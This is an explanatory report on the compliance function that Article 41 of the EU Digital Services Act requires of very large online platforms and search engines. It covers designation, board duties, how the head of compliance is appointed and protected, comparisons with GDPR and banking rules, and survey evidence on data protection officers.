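# The compliance function that the EU Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms

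## What Article 41 requires, and of whom

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's general law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Its duties increase with a service's reach, and the strictest apply to services that reach about a tenth or more of the EU's population each month. One of these duties, Article 41, requires the company behind such a service to set up a compliance function. This is an internal unit that monitors whether the company obeys the DSA, is independent of the staff who build, run and sell the product, and reports directly to the board. The duty has applied to Google, Meta and TikTok since the summer of 2023. It also applies to OpenAI because the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026.

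### How a service comes under the duty

The Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services count as "very large", a step the Act calls designation. Article 33 sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly active users in the EU (Council of the European Union, 2022). The Commission must adjust that number if the EU's population rises or falls by 5% or more from its 2020 level, which has not happened. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that the population has grown by 2.7 million since 2020 and finds the threshold adequate.

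Providers count their own users and publish the figure at least every six months. Anyone who sees content hosted on a platform counts as a user, as does anyone who enters a query on a search engine and sees the results. The Commission can ask for more data or use outside estimates, and the provider then has ten working days to respond.

How users are counted can determine whether a platform reaches the threshold, as it did for Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants. Only the other merchants' offers make it an "online platform" in the DSA's sense. Zalando argued that it could not tell which of its roughly 83 million users had seen those offers. The EU's General Court held in September 2025 that the Commission could therefore count all of them. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for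 third-party content. The second figure alone would put it well below the threshold.

The additional duties, including those in Article 41, start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation. A fast-growing company can be designated quickly. Shein opened its EU marketplace in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated by the end of that April. The Commission ends a designation when a service stays below the threshold for a full year, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025.

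The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (version of 6 November 2026) contains 28 services: 25 very large online platforms (VLOPs) and three very large online search engines (VLOSEs), namely Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, and its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives all three until January 2027 to comply. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists an internal compliance function among the things that newly designated companies now have to build.

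The 28 services have 23 providers. A provider is the legal entity that offers a service in the EU and is legally responsible for it, often an Irish subsidiary of an American or Chinese group. Article 41 applies to each provider rather than each service, so on a plain reading Google Ireland needs one compliance function for its five designated services. Meta Platforms Ireland and WhatsApp Ireland belong to the same group but are separate providers, so each needs its own.

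Only the Commission enforces Article 41. The article is in the part of the DSA on systemic risks, and recital 124 reserves supervision and enforcement of that part to the Commission. The national regulator in a service's home state, called the Digital Services Coordinator, keeps some administrative tasks under that part, such as vetting researchers who want platform data. It also shares enforcement of the DSA's more general duties with the Commission. Seventeen of the 28 services have Ireland as their home state, where the coordinator is Coimisiún na Méan. A compliance officer in Dublin therefore deals with both regulators, but only the Commission can fine the company for a badly built compliance function.

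### The duties that the function serves

Article 41 makes little sense without three neighbouring articles, because two of the function's six tasks refer to them directly.

Article 34 requires the provider to assess systemic risks, meaning harms that stem from the design, the functioning or the use of its service. The article groups them under four heads:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
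- damage to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm in connection with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must complete its first risk assessment by the day its duties begin and repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. This last assessment may be the most valuable of the three for a compliance officer, because it has to come before the product.

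Under Article 35 the provider must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found. The article lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, including redesigning a feature, adapting a recommender system, checking users' ages and marking deepfakes. The provider chooses among them but must give particular weight to the effect on fundamental rights.

Article 37 requires the provider to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers compliance with the DSA's chapter on due diligence, which includes Article 41. For each obligation, the auditor gives an audit conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, so the compliance function is assessed separately. If the audit opinion is positive with comments or negative, the auditor makes recommendations, and the provider has one month to adopt a report that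 either sets out how it will follow them or justifies why it will not.

### Why the law wants an internal unit

EU laws open with recitals, numbered statements of reasons that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. *DSA Recital 99* justifies the compliance function on the grounds that the systems these companies deploy are complex and present systemic risks to society. This explains why oversight is needed, but it doesn't fully explain why an employee should carry it out, given that the Act also provides for auditors and a regulator.

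The DSA probably requires compliance officers as well as auditors because an auditor comes once a year and looks mostly at what has already happened, while a compliance officer can look at a feature when engineers are still working on it. This fits the recital's statement that providers should involve the function "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues under the DSA, including the risk assessment and the choice of mitigation measures. No paragraph of Article 41 repeats that statement, so an officer whom the product team consults a week before launch has to base the complaint on the article's vaguer wording.

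### The seven paragraphs in order

**Paragraph 1** requires the provider to establish a compliance function that is independent from its operational functions and has one or more compliance officers, including a head. The legal minimum is therefore one person. The function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the management body, the provider's top decision-making organ and usually its board of directors. It must monitor compliance with the entire DSA, including how the provider labels advertisements and handles systemic risks.

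Under **paragraph 2**, the management body must ensure that compliance officers have the qualifications, knowledge, experience and ability for their tasks, and that the head is an "independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the compliance function". The head reports directly to the management body and may warn it of systemic risks or breaches of the DSA that affect or might affect the company. The paragraph gives the head a right to warn but no duty to do so, though the officers' task of seeing that risks are "properly reported on" comes close to one. A warning does not shift responsibility to the head, because the management body keeps its own responsibilities. Nobody can remove the head without the management body's prior approval, a protection that other compliance officers do not have.

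**Paragraph 3** gives the compliance officers their six tasks:

- cooperating with the Commission and the home coordinator;
- ensuring that the company identifies and properly reports all Article 34 risks, and that it takes adequate measures against them under Article 35;
- organising and supervising the company's activities relating to the independent audit;
- informing and advising management and employees about their duties under the DSA;
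- monitoring the company's compliance with the DSA;
- monitoring its compliance with any codes of conduct or crisis protocols to which it has committed itself.

Most of these tasks are ordinary work for a compliance department. The second is different because, unlike monitoring or advising, it is not within an officer's own power. Ensuring that a company takes effective measures against, say, harm to minors depends on engineers and product managers who do not work for the officer.

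**Paragraph 4** requires the provider to give the coordinator and the Commission the name and contact details of the head of compliance. This clerical duty is probably the easiest in the article to check.

Paragraph 5 requires the management body to define, oversee and answer for the governance arrangements that keep the function independent. These include the division of responsibilities inside the company, the prevention of conflicts of interest and the sound management of systemic risks. If the function is not independent in practice, the management body is responsible along with the head of the function.

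**Paragraph 6** requires the management body to approve, and review at least once a year, the company's strategies and policies for "taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating" systemic risks. The quoted wording also appears in EU banking law.

**Paragraph 7** requires the management body to devote sufficient time to risk management, take an active part in decisions about it and allocate adequate resources to it. Those resources are for managing the risks themselves and could include content moderators or safety engineers. Paragraph 1 covers the compliance function's own resources.

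Although Article 41 is titled "Compliance function", four of its seven paragraphs bind the management body, two bind the provider as a company, and only one binds the compliance officers.

### The function as a second line

The three lines model is a standard way for corporate risk managers to describe such arrangements. The first line is operations, the people who run the product and are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line monitors and challenges them, and the third, internal audit, checks the other two. Article 41 does not use the term, but the function it describes belongs in the second line because it is separate from operations, monitors and advises, and can take concerns to people senior to those it monitors.

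The word "ensuring" in paragraph 3 makes the fit imperfect. An officer who takes it literally might design mitigation measures or write the risk assessment, because that is the surest way to get them done. Under Recital 99, officers should even be able to "operationalise" measures. But an officer who has written the assessment is then monitoring their own work, which weakens the separation in paragraph 1. The safer reading is that operational staff write the assessment and design the measures, while the compliance function tests, objects and reports upward, although the text does not require providers to divide the work this way. Article 41 also does not require a third line, so a provider without an internal audit department could comply with it. The Article 37 auditor would then be the only independent check on the compliance function besides the board and the Commission.

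### What the text fixes and what it leaves open

An outsider can verify some of these requirements from a company's minutes and organisation chart. The company must have a head of compliance and give that person's name to both regulators. The head must report directly to the management body and cannot be removed without its prior approval. The management body must also review the risk strategies and policies at least once a year.

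Article 41 states its other requirements in general terms. It requires "sufficient" resources but sets no minimum staff or budget. It also does not specify how often the head of the compliance function must report to the board, or who appoints the head. This looseness is defensible, because the same seven paragraphs have to work for both Google Ireland and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, and a headcount that suited one would be absurd for the other. But it also makes it hard to prove that resources are insufficient until something has gone wrong.

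"Independent" is the most important word that Article 41 leaves undefined, although the legislators defined it for auditors in Article 37. In the Council of the European Union's text, an audit firm must not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the twelve months before the audit and must commit to selling none in the twelve months after. It may not audit the same provider under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. Article 41 has no comparable rules for the head of compliance, such as whether the head's bonus may depend on the growth of the service or whether the head may hold a second post in the legal department. Paragraph 5 leaves such questions to the management body.

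Article 37 empowers the Commission to adopt detailed rules on audits. There is no equivalent power for the compliance function, so boards, auditors, the Commission and eventually courts decide case by case what the adjectives in Article 41 mean. The review that the Act required by November 2025 did not extend to these terms, since its mandate covered the designation rules and the DSA's interaction with other EU laws. The public sees the function mainly through the audit. Article 42 requires providers to publish their risk assessment results, mitigation measures and audit reports, but not what the head of compliance told the board.

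The last gap is that nothing in Article 41's seven paragraphs allows the head of compliance to stop or delay a launch. The head can point out that Article 34 requires an assessment before a risky feature goes live, and can take the objection straight to the management body. If the directors properly discuss the objection and launch anyway, they may well breach Article 34 or 35, but it is much less clear that they breach Article 41.

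## Finding the responsible board and what that board must do

The board that Article 41 refers to is the provider's, and the provider is seldom the company at the top of the group. YouTube's provider is Google Ireland Limited, a private company with its registered office in Dublin. The service depends on systems that Google LLC, an American company in the same group, runs with its subsidiaries.

Google Ireland bears the duty to comply, and the audit reports show that it meets this duty partly by asking a more powerful company in its group to act. Google (2025) published an audit of its app store, Google Play, by the accounting firm EY, which opens with a statement from Google Ireland's management. The managers accept responsibility for compliance, then add that the company "has requested that Google LLC" and its subsidiaries take certain actions needed to comply. They made almost the same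 statement a year earlier in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), where they also called themselves "solely responsible" for YouTube's processes and controls.

Other groups have the same split. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* name Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider of Facebook and Instagram, and the auditor BDO addressed its report on X (2025) to the directors of X's Irish entity. Microsoft has two Irish providers, one for Bing and one for LinkedIn, and therefore two boards to prepare. The Wikimedia Foundation both offers and runs Wikipedia, so it does not have this split.

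### What "management body" means

The DSA doesn't define "management body" in Article 3, which lists its definitions, or in Article 41. The one clue is in Article 41(2), which mentions the body's "supervisory and managerial functions" (Prighter's *Article 41 Compliance function* reproduces the full article). That phrase describes an Irish board well, since the same directors both run the company and supervise its executives. It is less helpful for a German provider such as Zalando, where a management board runs the business and a separate supervisory board oversees it. There the management board should probably take the decisions that Article 41 requires, with the head of compliance free to warn both boards.

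EU banking law defines "management body" as the organ or organs that national law empowers to set an institution's strategy and oversee its management, including the people who actually direct the business. Article 41 shares other wording with banking law, so a court might well consult this definition, although it doesn't bind platforms.

Some providers seem not to have settled which body is their management body. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that auditors' negative remarks in the first year included the absence of formally established management bodies. A provider can easily avoid this by having its board pass a dated resolution that names itself as the management body, and the compliance function's charter can repeat the designation. EY checked for such a designation in Google Ireland's policies and charters and found it.

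### Four candidates

The natural choice is the provider's full board. This fits the wording of the article, and the board's members are already legally responsible for what the company does. Google Ireland chose its full board. But the directors may meet only a few times a year, know little about recommender systems and have no engineers of their own to instruct.

A board committee can spend more time on compliance, and the provider can choose its members for their expertise or their independence from the business. But Article 41 places its duties on the management body and does not mention delegation. A careful provider would let the committee read the long papers and question the staff. The full board would still make the decisions named in the article, such as the yearly approval of risk strategies and any removal of the head of compliance.

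Reporting to the chief executive is the weakest option, although it is quicker and a chief executive can order a product team to change something the same day. The chief executive usually directs the operational functions from which compliance has to be independent, so the head of compliance would be reporting to the person with the most to lose from a warning. It is also doubtful whether one person counts as a "body" where the company has a board.

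The parent's board has the real power over the product. Google and Meta do report at that level under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes competition rules on large "gatekeeper" companies and requires a very similar compliance function. Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025) lists Alphabet Inc., the group's parent, as the reporting company. Alphabet's DMA compliance function reports to the Audit and Compliance Committee, to which the board has delegated authority for compliance matters, but removing the head of the function requires the full board's prior approval. Meta (2024) also describes regular direct reporting on the DMA to an independent committee of its board.

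The DMA allows this because it addresses the corporate group as a whole. The DSA addresses the provider, so a head of compliance who reported only to Alphabet's directors would not be reporting to the management body of Google Ireland. It makes sense to include the parent's board as a second recipient. The head could report to the provider's own full board, as the DSA requires, and send the same warnings to the parent's audit committee, which can act on them.

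### One board for five services

Google Ireland provides Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY wrote a separate audit report for each service, and the company adopted one response to all five. It also issues one yearly risk report covering all five. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) lists 42 "risk statements", each describing one kind of harm a service might cause. If staff rate every statement for every service, the directors are responsible for 210 ratings.

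Debating all 210 ratings would be a poor use of the directors' time, and no board will do it. A single board can compare the services and see that one is spending heavily on a small risk while another leaves a larger one alone, which five separate boards could not. But it may discuss YouTube for most of the meeting and approve the strategy for Maps without discussion. Article 41(6) refers to the risks to which "the" platform or search engine is exposed, in the singular, so it is safer for the board to approve a strategy for each service by name, even if one paper covers all five.

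### The board's duties and the records that would prove them

A platform can document the independence arrangements in paragraph 5 with a charter that has a date and version number, a chart of who writes the risk assessment and who checks it, a register of conflicts of interest, and a minute showing that the directors reviewed all of these within the year. For Google Play, EY read policies, agendas and excerpts of minutes, and concluded that the board had overseen the compliance function and kept it separate from the team that carries out the risk assessment.

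It is easy to establish when a board gave the yearly approval required by paragraph 6, but harder to judge whether it approved the right thing. In the year to May 2025, Google Ireland's board reviewed and approved what EY calls an assurance plan for the 2024 risk assessment, presented by the compliance function. EY accepted this as proof of the required approval, on the ground that the plan included the strategies and policies for managing the risks. The title suggests a narrower document, since an assurance plan normally sets out how one team will check another's work, and a board can approve that without deciding how much risk the company should accept. The plan may contain more than its title implies, but a provider that wants to be safe should have its board vote on the strategy itself.

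Such a strategy would start from the results of the risk assessment. Google's method first estimates each risk as if the company had no safeguards, then reviews the safeguards and estimates the remaining, or residual, risk. The board's role is to decide which residual risks are too high, what the company will do about them, by what date, and who will be responsible. Minutes that record these decisions are much stronger evidence than minutes that say only that the board "noted" a report.

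The paragraph 7 tests for time and involvement depend heavily on definitions that Google Ireland wrote. It treats "sufficient time" as met if time is available as required at scheduled meetings and the directors are available for other meetings. "Active involvement" means that the board is regularly informed and "has the opportunity to consider, raise queries, and input", so a board could meet this definition without ever asking a question. EY's professional standards prohibit it from devising its own criteria. It can reject a company's definition as inadequate, but it applied these two.

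EY then looked at agendas and excerpts of minutes from the quarterly and additional meetings and found the number of meetings reasonable. It asked the board whether it had devoted enough time, and the board confirmed that it had. This is weak evidence of the board's involvement. Better evidence would be minutes that record a director's question, management's answer and any resulting change to the proposal. To document the time spent, the company could record when directors received the papers and how long they discussed them, though a long discussion may still lack substance.

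Providing adequate resources is the most measurable of the board's duties, but the published tests cover it least. EY's description of its work on paragraph 7 lists policies, charters, agendas and minutes, but no budget. A useful record would show what the safety teams asked for, what the board granted and why the two figures differ. If a director objects that a measure has too few engineers and the board goes ahead anyway, that belongs in the minutes too. Such an entry is uncomfortable to write, and it is one of the few that a board treating its duties as a formality would be unlikely to produce.

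The Commission already asks for some of this under the DMA. Its reporting form requires copies of the documents that the management body approved in its latest review, with the date, the list of participants and any agenda or minutes. Google supplied its answer confidentially. The DSA has no matching form, so a provider must decide for itself which records to keep.

EY's report suggests that this part of the work still lacked a routine. For paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 41, EY wrote that it had tested the evidence directly "although controls existed" (a control is a repeatable step that a company builds in so that a duty gets done). EY left those words out for paragraphs 5 to 7, which under its published method means that Google Ireland had no control closely matching many aspects of the requirement. Google Play still received a positive conclusion on all seven paragraphs. The gap was not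 unusual, as KPMG found that auditors often had to test Article 41 directly because governance controls were absent.

### A year of board business

A fixed calendar is the simplest control for these duties. A guide from KPMG's Irish firm (KPMG, 2024) advised companies to agree with the board how often it would receive DSA reports, how much of each meeting they would take up and what information they would contain. The calendar below is an invented example for a provider with several services. Its fixed dates come from Google Ireland, which agreed EY's terms on 10 January 2025 and received the audit reports on 27 August. The risk report is filed on 28 August, as Google's was in 2024.

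| Meeting | Papers | Decision to record | Paragraph of Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, scheduled | Compliance monitoring plan; audit terms; staffing and qualifications of the compliance function | Approve the plan; grant or refuse the posts requested | 1, 2 and 5 |
| April, scheduled | Charter; division of responsibilities; register of conflicts of interest | Adopt or amend each document | 5 |
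| July, scheduled | Draft risk assessment for each service; written comments from the head of compliance; costed options for the highest residual risks | Choose among the options; set money and staff | 7 |
| Mid-August, extra | Final risk strategies and policies, service by service | Approve them or send them back, before 28 August | 6 |
| Mid-September, extra | Audit reports; draft reply to each recommendation | Accept recommendations or give reasons for refusing, before 27 September | 5 and 7 |
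| October, scheduled | Progress and spending on each measure; private session with the head of compliance | Correct late or underfunded measures; record any warning and the reply | 2 and 7 |
| Any month, extra | Risk assessment for a new feature with a critical effect on risk | Support, change or oppose the launch | 7 |

The September meeting shows why meeting quarterly isn't enough. A board that met in July and next in October would miss the whole month allowed for responding to the auditor's recommendations. Article 37 doesn't specify who inside the company adopts the response, so executives could do it alone. But the response determines which risk measures the company will change, and it would be hard to call a board actively involved if it first read the document after the regulator did. In the first audit year, Google Ireland received EY's report on 27 September 2024 and sent its response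 on 27 October, using the full month. It published the reports on 28 November, about a month before the legal deadline.

Suppose the July papers for a video service report that autoplay keeps many teenagers watching past midnight. Staff propose either a reminder screen, which costs almost nothing, or turning autoplay off by default for minors, which needs eight engineers until December and will reduce viewing. The head of compliance writes that the reminder alone is unlikely to lower the risk much. When a director asks for evidence, the head cites an internal trial. The board chooses to turn autoplay off by default for minors and assigns the eight engineers.

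In August the board approves the strategy for the video service, which includes the measure with a named owner and a deadline. In October the progress paper shows five engineers working on the measure instead of eight, because another project took three. The board asks for the three back and sets a date for the answer. An auditor who read those three sets of minutes would have evidence for each element of paragraph 7 and a dated approval for paragraph 6, and could check the evidence against staffing records. The auditor would learn very little from a minute saying that the directors had "discussed DSA risk management".

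### Can a subsidiary's board decide anything?

All of this could be a formality. A subsidiary's directors are often group executives whose careers and share awards depend on the parent, which can usually replace them. They may receive a finished risk assessment and a budget set in California, approve both on time, and leave flawless records without having influenced any of the decisions. Google Ireland's documents do little to rule this out, since its definition of involvement requires only the opportunity to speak, and its management describes compliance as something it has partly requested from Google LLC.

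The best reply is that the subsidiary offers the service in the EU, so its board can refuse to offer a particular feature there, whatever happens in the rest of the world. This is technically realistic. To comply with the DMA, Google built consent choices for data sharing between its services and treats signed-out visitors with European internet addresses as not having consented. The directors also have their own reason to use this power, because their company has to answer for the decision. An executive who would readily approve a proposal in a group-level meeting may read it more carefully as a director of that company.

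The reply shows that a subsidiary's board can decide, but not that it does. A parent that wants a launch badly enough can replace the directors with more agreeable ones, because directors lack the head of compliance's protection from removal. The published audits can't show whether the board really decides. EY saw excerpts of minutes, and the public sees only EY's summary of them, so readers might not be able to tell a board that argued for three hours from one that signed in ten minutes.

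To answer the objection, a provider could make a written agreement with its parent. The subsidiary's board could then require a change to a system that the parent runs, and the parent would have to make the change by a deadline or refuse in writing with reasons. The requests that Google Ireland describes may already work roughly like this, though its audit reports do not give the terms. Under such an agreement, the log of requests and answers would be the most informative record in the file. If the parent had accepted every request, an auditor would want to know whether the board had ever asked for anything expensive. If the parent had refused one, the directors would have to choose between withholding the feature in Europe and explaining to the Commission why they went ahead.

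## Appointing the head and protecting the function's independence

The board depends on the head of compliance to tell it when the company is breaking the DSA or running a serious risk. But the head monitors people who may have more power in the company, and reports findings that the board may not welcome. The head's independence therefore depends heavily on how the board fills the post and what it puts in writing before the first serious disagreement.

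A newly designated provider has four months to appoint the head. A senior hire with a three-month notice period would use up most of that time, so some providers will probably start with an interim head. An interim head must meet the same conditions under Article 41 as a permanent one.

### The appointment, step by step

The first step in appointing the head is to write the role description. It can copy the six tasks from Article 41(3), but it should also list the jobs the head does not do, to keep the function separate from operations. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidance for banks, regards control staff as independent only if they perform no operational tasks within the activities they monitor. On a platform, this condition would keep the head from running content moderation, approving changes to the ranking system or writing the risk assessment.

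Article 41 does not specify the fields in which the head must be competent, so the role description should. Sensible choices are the DSA itself, how engineers test product changes, and some of the harms in Article 34. Companies can overlook even requirements that a law spells out. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law. National regulators surveyed these officers and their employers in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the regulators together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). In the median country, only about 75% of respondents listed that expert knowledge as a requirement for the role.

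Next, the board assesses the candidate. Article 41(2) makes the board responsible for the head's qualifications and independence, so it should not simply accept the chief executive's recommendation. The directors can interview the finalists and record the evidence they relied on for each requirement. They should also consider the candidate's previous job. An engineering manager who built the recommender system last year would spend much of the first year as head checking their own work. A board could require internal candidates to observe the same twelve-month gap that the DSA sets for auditors.

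A platform's board chooses the head of compliance without needing a regulator's approval. Belgian financial supervision is stricter. According to the National Bank of Belgium's guidance page *Compliance function*, the bank and the markets regulator FSMA consult each other on each new head of compliance at firms they both supervise, and may interview the candidate jointly. Once appointed, the head needs at least 40 hours of training every three years.

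The head of compliance must report directly to the management body. An executive can handle administrative matters such as leave and expenses, which a board that meets quarterly won't handle, as long as the board sets the head's goals and pay and appraises their performance. Otherwise, the executive who writes the appraisal is the head's real superior, whatever the organisation chart shows. One authority in the EDPB's review found charts that connected the data protection officer to top management only by a dotted line.

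The charter then turns these arrangements into rules that the board adopts. It is most useful for rights that Article 41 leaves out. For example, Article 41 guarantees access to the management body but doesn't mention systems, experiment results or design documents, whereas the GDPR requires organisations to give their data protection officer access to personal data and the operations that use it. A compliance head who has to ask a product manager for every test result will see only what the manager chooses to share. The charter can grant direct access to these sources, set how many weeks before a launch staff must consult the function, and set a deadline for answering its objections. The EDPB suggests a similar document for data protection officers, an "engagement letter" that sets out their duties and working conditions, and recommends that officers be able to collect evidence of interference.

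Once the head takes up the post, the provider notifies the home coordinator and the Commission, and it should do so again whenever the head changes. It does not have to publish the head's contact details, and platform users have no right under the DSA to contact the head. The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to publish contact details for their data protection officer and allows anyone whose data they hold to contact that officer.

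The charter should also cover how the head's job can end. Article 41 requires the board's approval before the head is removed, but it doesn't define removal. A well-drafted charter would define it to include the non-renewal of a fixed-term contract, a transfer to another post and a reorganisation that abolishes the position. It could also let the head address the directors before they vote and require the minutes to record the directors' reasons.

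### From data protection officer to bank risk manager

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2020) set out a different kind of post from the one in the final Act. Its Article 32, titled "Compliance officers", resembled the GDPR's rules on data protection officers. Both allowed the officer to be an employee or an outside contractor, required the company to provide the necessary resources, and made the officer report to "the highest management level". Article 32 did not provide for a head of the function, regulate removal or list duties for the board.

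The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote the article almost completely in its negotiating position of November 2021. It replaced the compliance officers with a "compliance function", added a head of that function and required the board's approval to remove the head.

Most of the new wording matches the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), which sets rules for banks. Article 76 of that directive requires a bank to have a risk management function independent from its operational functions, with "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body". The head must be an "independent senior manager with distinct responsibility" for the function. Article 41 repeats both phrases almost unchanged. It also includes the right to warn the board and the board's duties to approve risk policies and devote "sufficient time"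 to risk, as the directive does.

The DMA shows this origin even more clearly. Its Article 28, on the compliance function of gatekeepers, requires the board to approve policies for "taking up, managing and monitoring the compliance" with the Act. The verb "taking up" is probably left over from the bank directive, since it fits the risks a bank takes up when it lends money but does not fit compliance.

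The platform rule therefore moved from the data protection model to the banking one. It was based on the rule for banks' risk managers, which helps to explain why Article 41 makes compliance officers responsible for "ensuring" that the company identifies its risks, a task that was not in the Commission's draft. In the bank directive, the risk function ensures that all material risks are "identified, measured and properly reported". The DSA omits "measured", perhaps because a bank can quantify a bad loan more easily than a platform can quantify damage to an election.

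The Council wanted the management body to "appoint" the head, but the final Act only requires it to ensure that the head is an independent senior manager. An executive can therefore choose the head, although only the management body can approve a removal. The Council also wanted the head to report "independent from senior management", a phrase that the bank directive uses but the final Act omits. The omission makes it easier for a provider to argue that an executive may comment on the head's report before the management body sees it, although the requirement to report "directly" supports the opposite reading.

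The table compares the main protections in the four texts.

| Protection | GDPR, data protection officer | Bank directive, head of risk | Commission's 2020 proposal | Article 41, head of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct report | To the highest management level | To the board in its supervisory role, where necessary | To the highest management level | To the management body |
| Ban on instructions about the work | Yes | No | No, only a general duty to ensure independence | No |
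| Ban on dismissal or penalties for doing the job | Yes | No | No | No |
| Board approval before removal | No | Yes, in its supervisory role | No | Yes |
| Involvement in decisions | In all data protection issues, in good time | In all material risk decisions | Not in the article | Only in Recital 99 |
| Second job | Allowed without a conflict of interest | Allowed in simpler banks without a conflict | No specific rule | No specific rule |
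| Outside contractor | Allowed | No specific rule | Allowed | No specific rule |

Article 28 of the DMA matches Article 41 of the DSA on direct reporting, instructions, penalties and removal. The bank column gives the rules as they stood when legislators wrote the DSA. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) has since amended the bank directive, and most of the changes apply from January 2026.

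Article 41 is stricter in some respects than the bank rule it derives from. The head reports directly to the board in all cases instead of "where necessary", and the board reviews the risk policies at least once a year instead of "periodically".

The most serious loss is probably the right to take part in decisions. The GDPR and the bank directive both require the company to involve the officer or the function. The DSA uses the GDPR's wording on timely involvement only in the non-binding Recital 99.

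The DSA also weakened the rule on removal that it adapted from banking. In a bank, the board must approve the removal "in its supervisory function", meaning as overseer of the executives. Article 41 requires approval only from the management body as a whole. Executive directors whose projects the head has criticised could therefore vote on the head's removal, unless the charter excludes them.

The bank directive also requires significant banks to have a risk committee of non-executive directors, which examines whether the bank's pay incentives take risk into account. Article 41 does not require such a committee or such an examination.

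### A vote before removal, but no ban on retaliation

The GDPR forbids an organisation from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks. Article 41 of the DSA contains no such ban. The ban was already missing from the Commission's proposal, when the article still followed the GDPR in most other ways, so legislators did not give it up in exchange for requiring board approval to remove the head of compliance.

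The GDPR's protection depends on the employer's reason for acting. An employer may dismiss the data protection officer for unrelated misconduct without asking the board, but it may not punish the officer in any way for an unwelcome opinion. Article 41(2) instead requires the board to approve a removal beforehand, but it doesn't list any reasons that would make the removal unlawful.

Suppose a head of compliance warns the board in June that a new feature for teenagers breaches the DSA. By December the company has halved the head's bonus and moved three of the function's seven staff to other teams. The head still has the job, so the rule on removal doesn't apply. A data protection officer in the same position could argue that this was an unlawful penalty. The head of compliance would have to argue that a function which loses staff for giving warnings is neither independent nor adequately resourced,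 so the provider has breached paragraph 1 and the board has breached paragraph 5. That argument is good, but whether it succeeds would depend on how a court interprets "independent".

The board vote has the practical advantage of being easy to prove, because the company either has a dated resolution or does not. An officer who alleges retaliation, by contrast, must show why the employer acted, and few employers put a retaliatory motive in writing.

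A provider can have both protections by copying the GDPR's sentence into the charter and the head's employment contract. This would be weaker than a statutory ban because the head would have to enforce the contract personally, perhaps against a former employer. Employment law may also offer some protection, depending on the country.

### How the older models have worked

The evidence on data protection officers is extensive but uneven. For the review that the EDPB published in January 2024, 25 data protection authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers. Of the 17,490 replies, 15,108 came from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. The EDPB gave each country's result equal weight, although one authority processed 10 answers and another 10,257.

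Many of these organisations did not follow even the GDPR's clearest rules. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries the figure was above 20%. On average, 17% said the officer was not expected to report to the highest management level, although the law requires it, and another 45% said the officer reported only once or twice a year. About a fifth said the officer also took part in decisions on how the organisation processed personal data, which the officer is supposed to check.

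Reports of retaliation were much rarer. In no country did more than 4.35% of respondents report that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. This could mean that the ban works, that employers were reluctant to admit retaliation to a regulator, or that officers avoided giving offence. One authority worried that officers who don't control their own budget may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear of cuts. In the median country, only 47% of the officers who had a budget managed it themselves.

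A survey of data protection officers themselves helps check employers' answers for bias. CEDPO's *DPO Survey 2024 Results Report* (2024), from a confederation of European data protection associations, found that 82% could freely contact the board or senior management. But 52% reported to top management only once or twice a year, and 16% said no reporting was necessary. The last two figures are close to the EDPB's, so employers' answers about reporting probably weren't very biased. In 39% of cases, organisations rarely or never documented their reasons for rejecting the officer's advice.

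Together the two surveys suggest that an officer of this kind is more likely to be ignored than punished. That makes frequent reporting and written replies to advice at least as valuable as protection from dismissal. This lesson applies to platforms only with caution, because data protection officers also work in schools, town halls and small firms, and the EDPB's common questionnaire did not cover the organisation's size. Private organisations also did better than public ones on resources. An average of 91% of respondents called the officer's resources sufficient where authorities surveyed only the private sector, against 66% where they surveyed only public bodies.

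Neither survey measured whether an independent officer makes the organisation behave better. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), which studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. It combined hand-collected details of each company's risk management into an index of the function's strength and independence, based partly on how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

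Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that a higher score went with lower risk over the whole period from 2000 to 2008, even after they controlled for size, profitability, the chief executive's pay incentives and each company's fixed characteristics. The control for fixed characteristics matters most, because it rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation. The 2013 journal version extended the period to 1995–2010 and linked a higher score in the previous year to a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets. Companies with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

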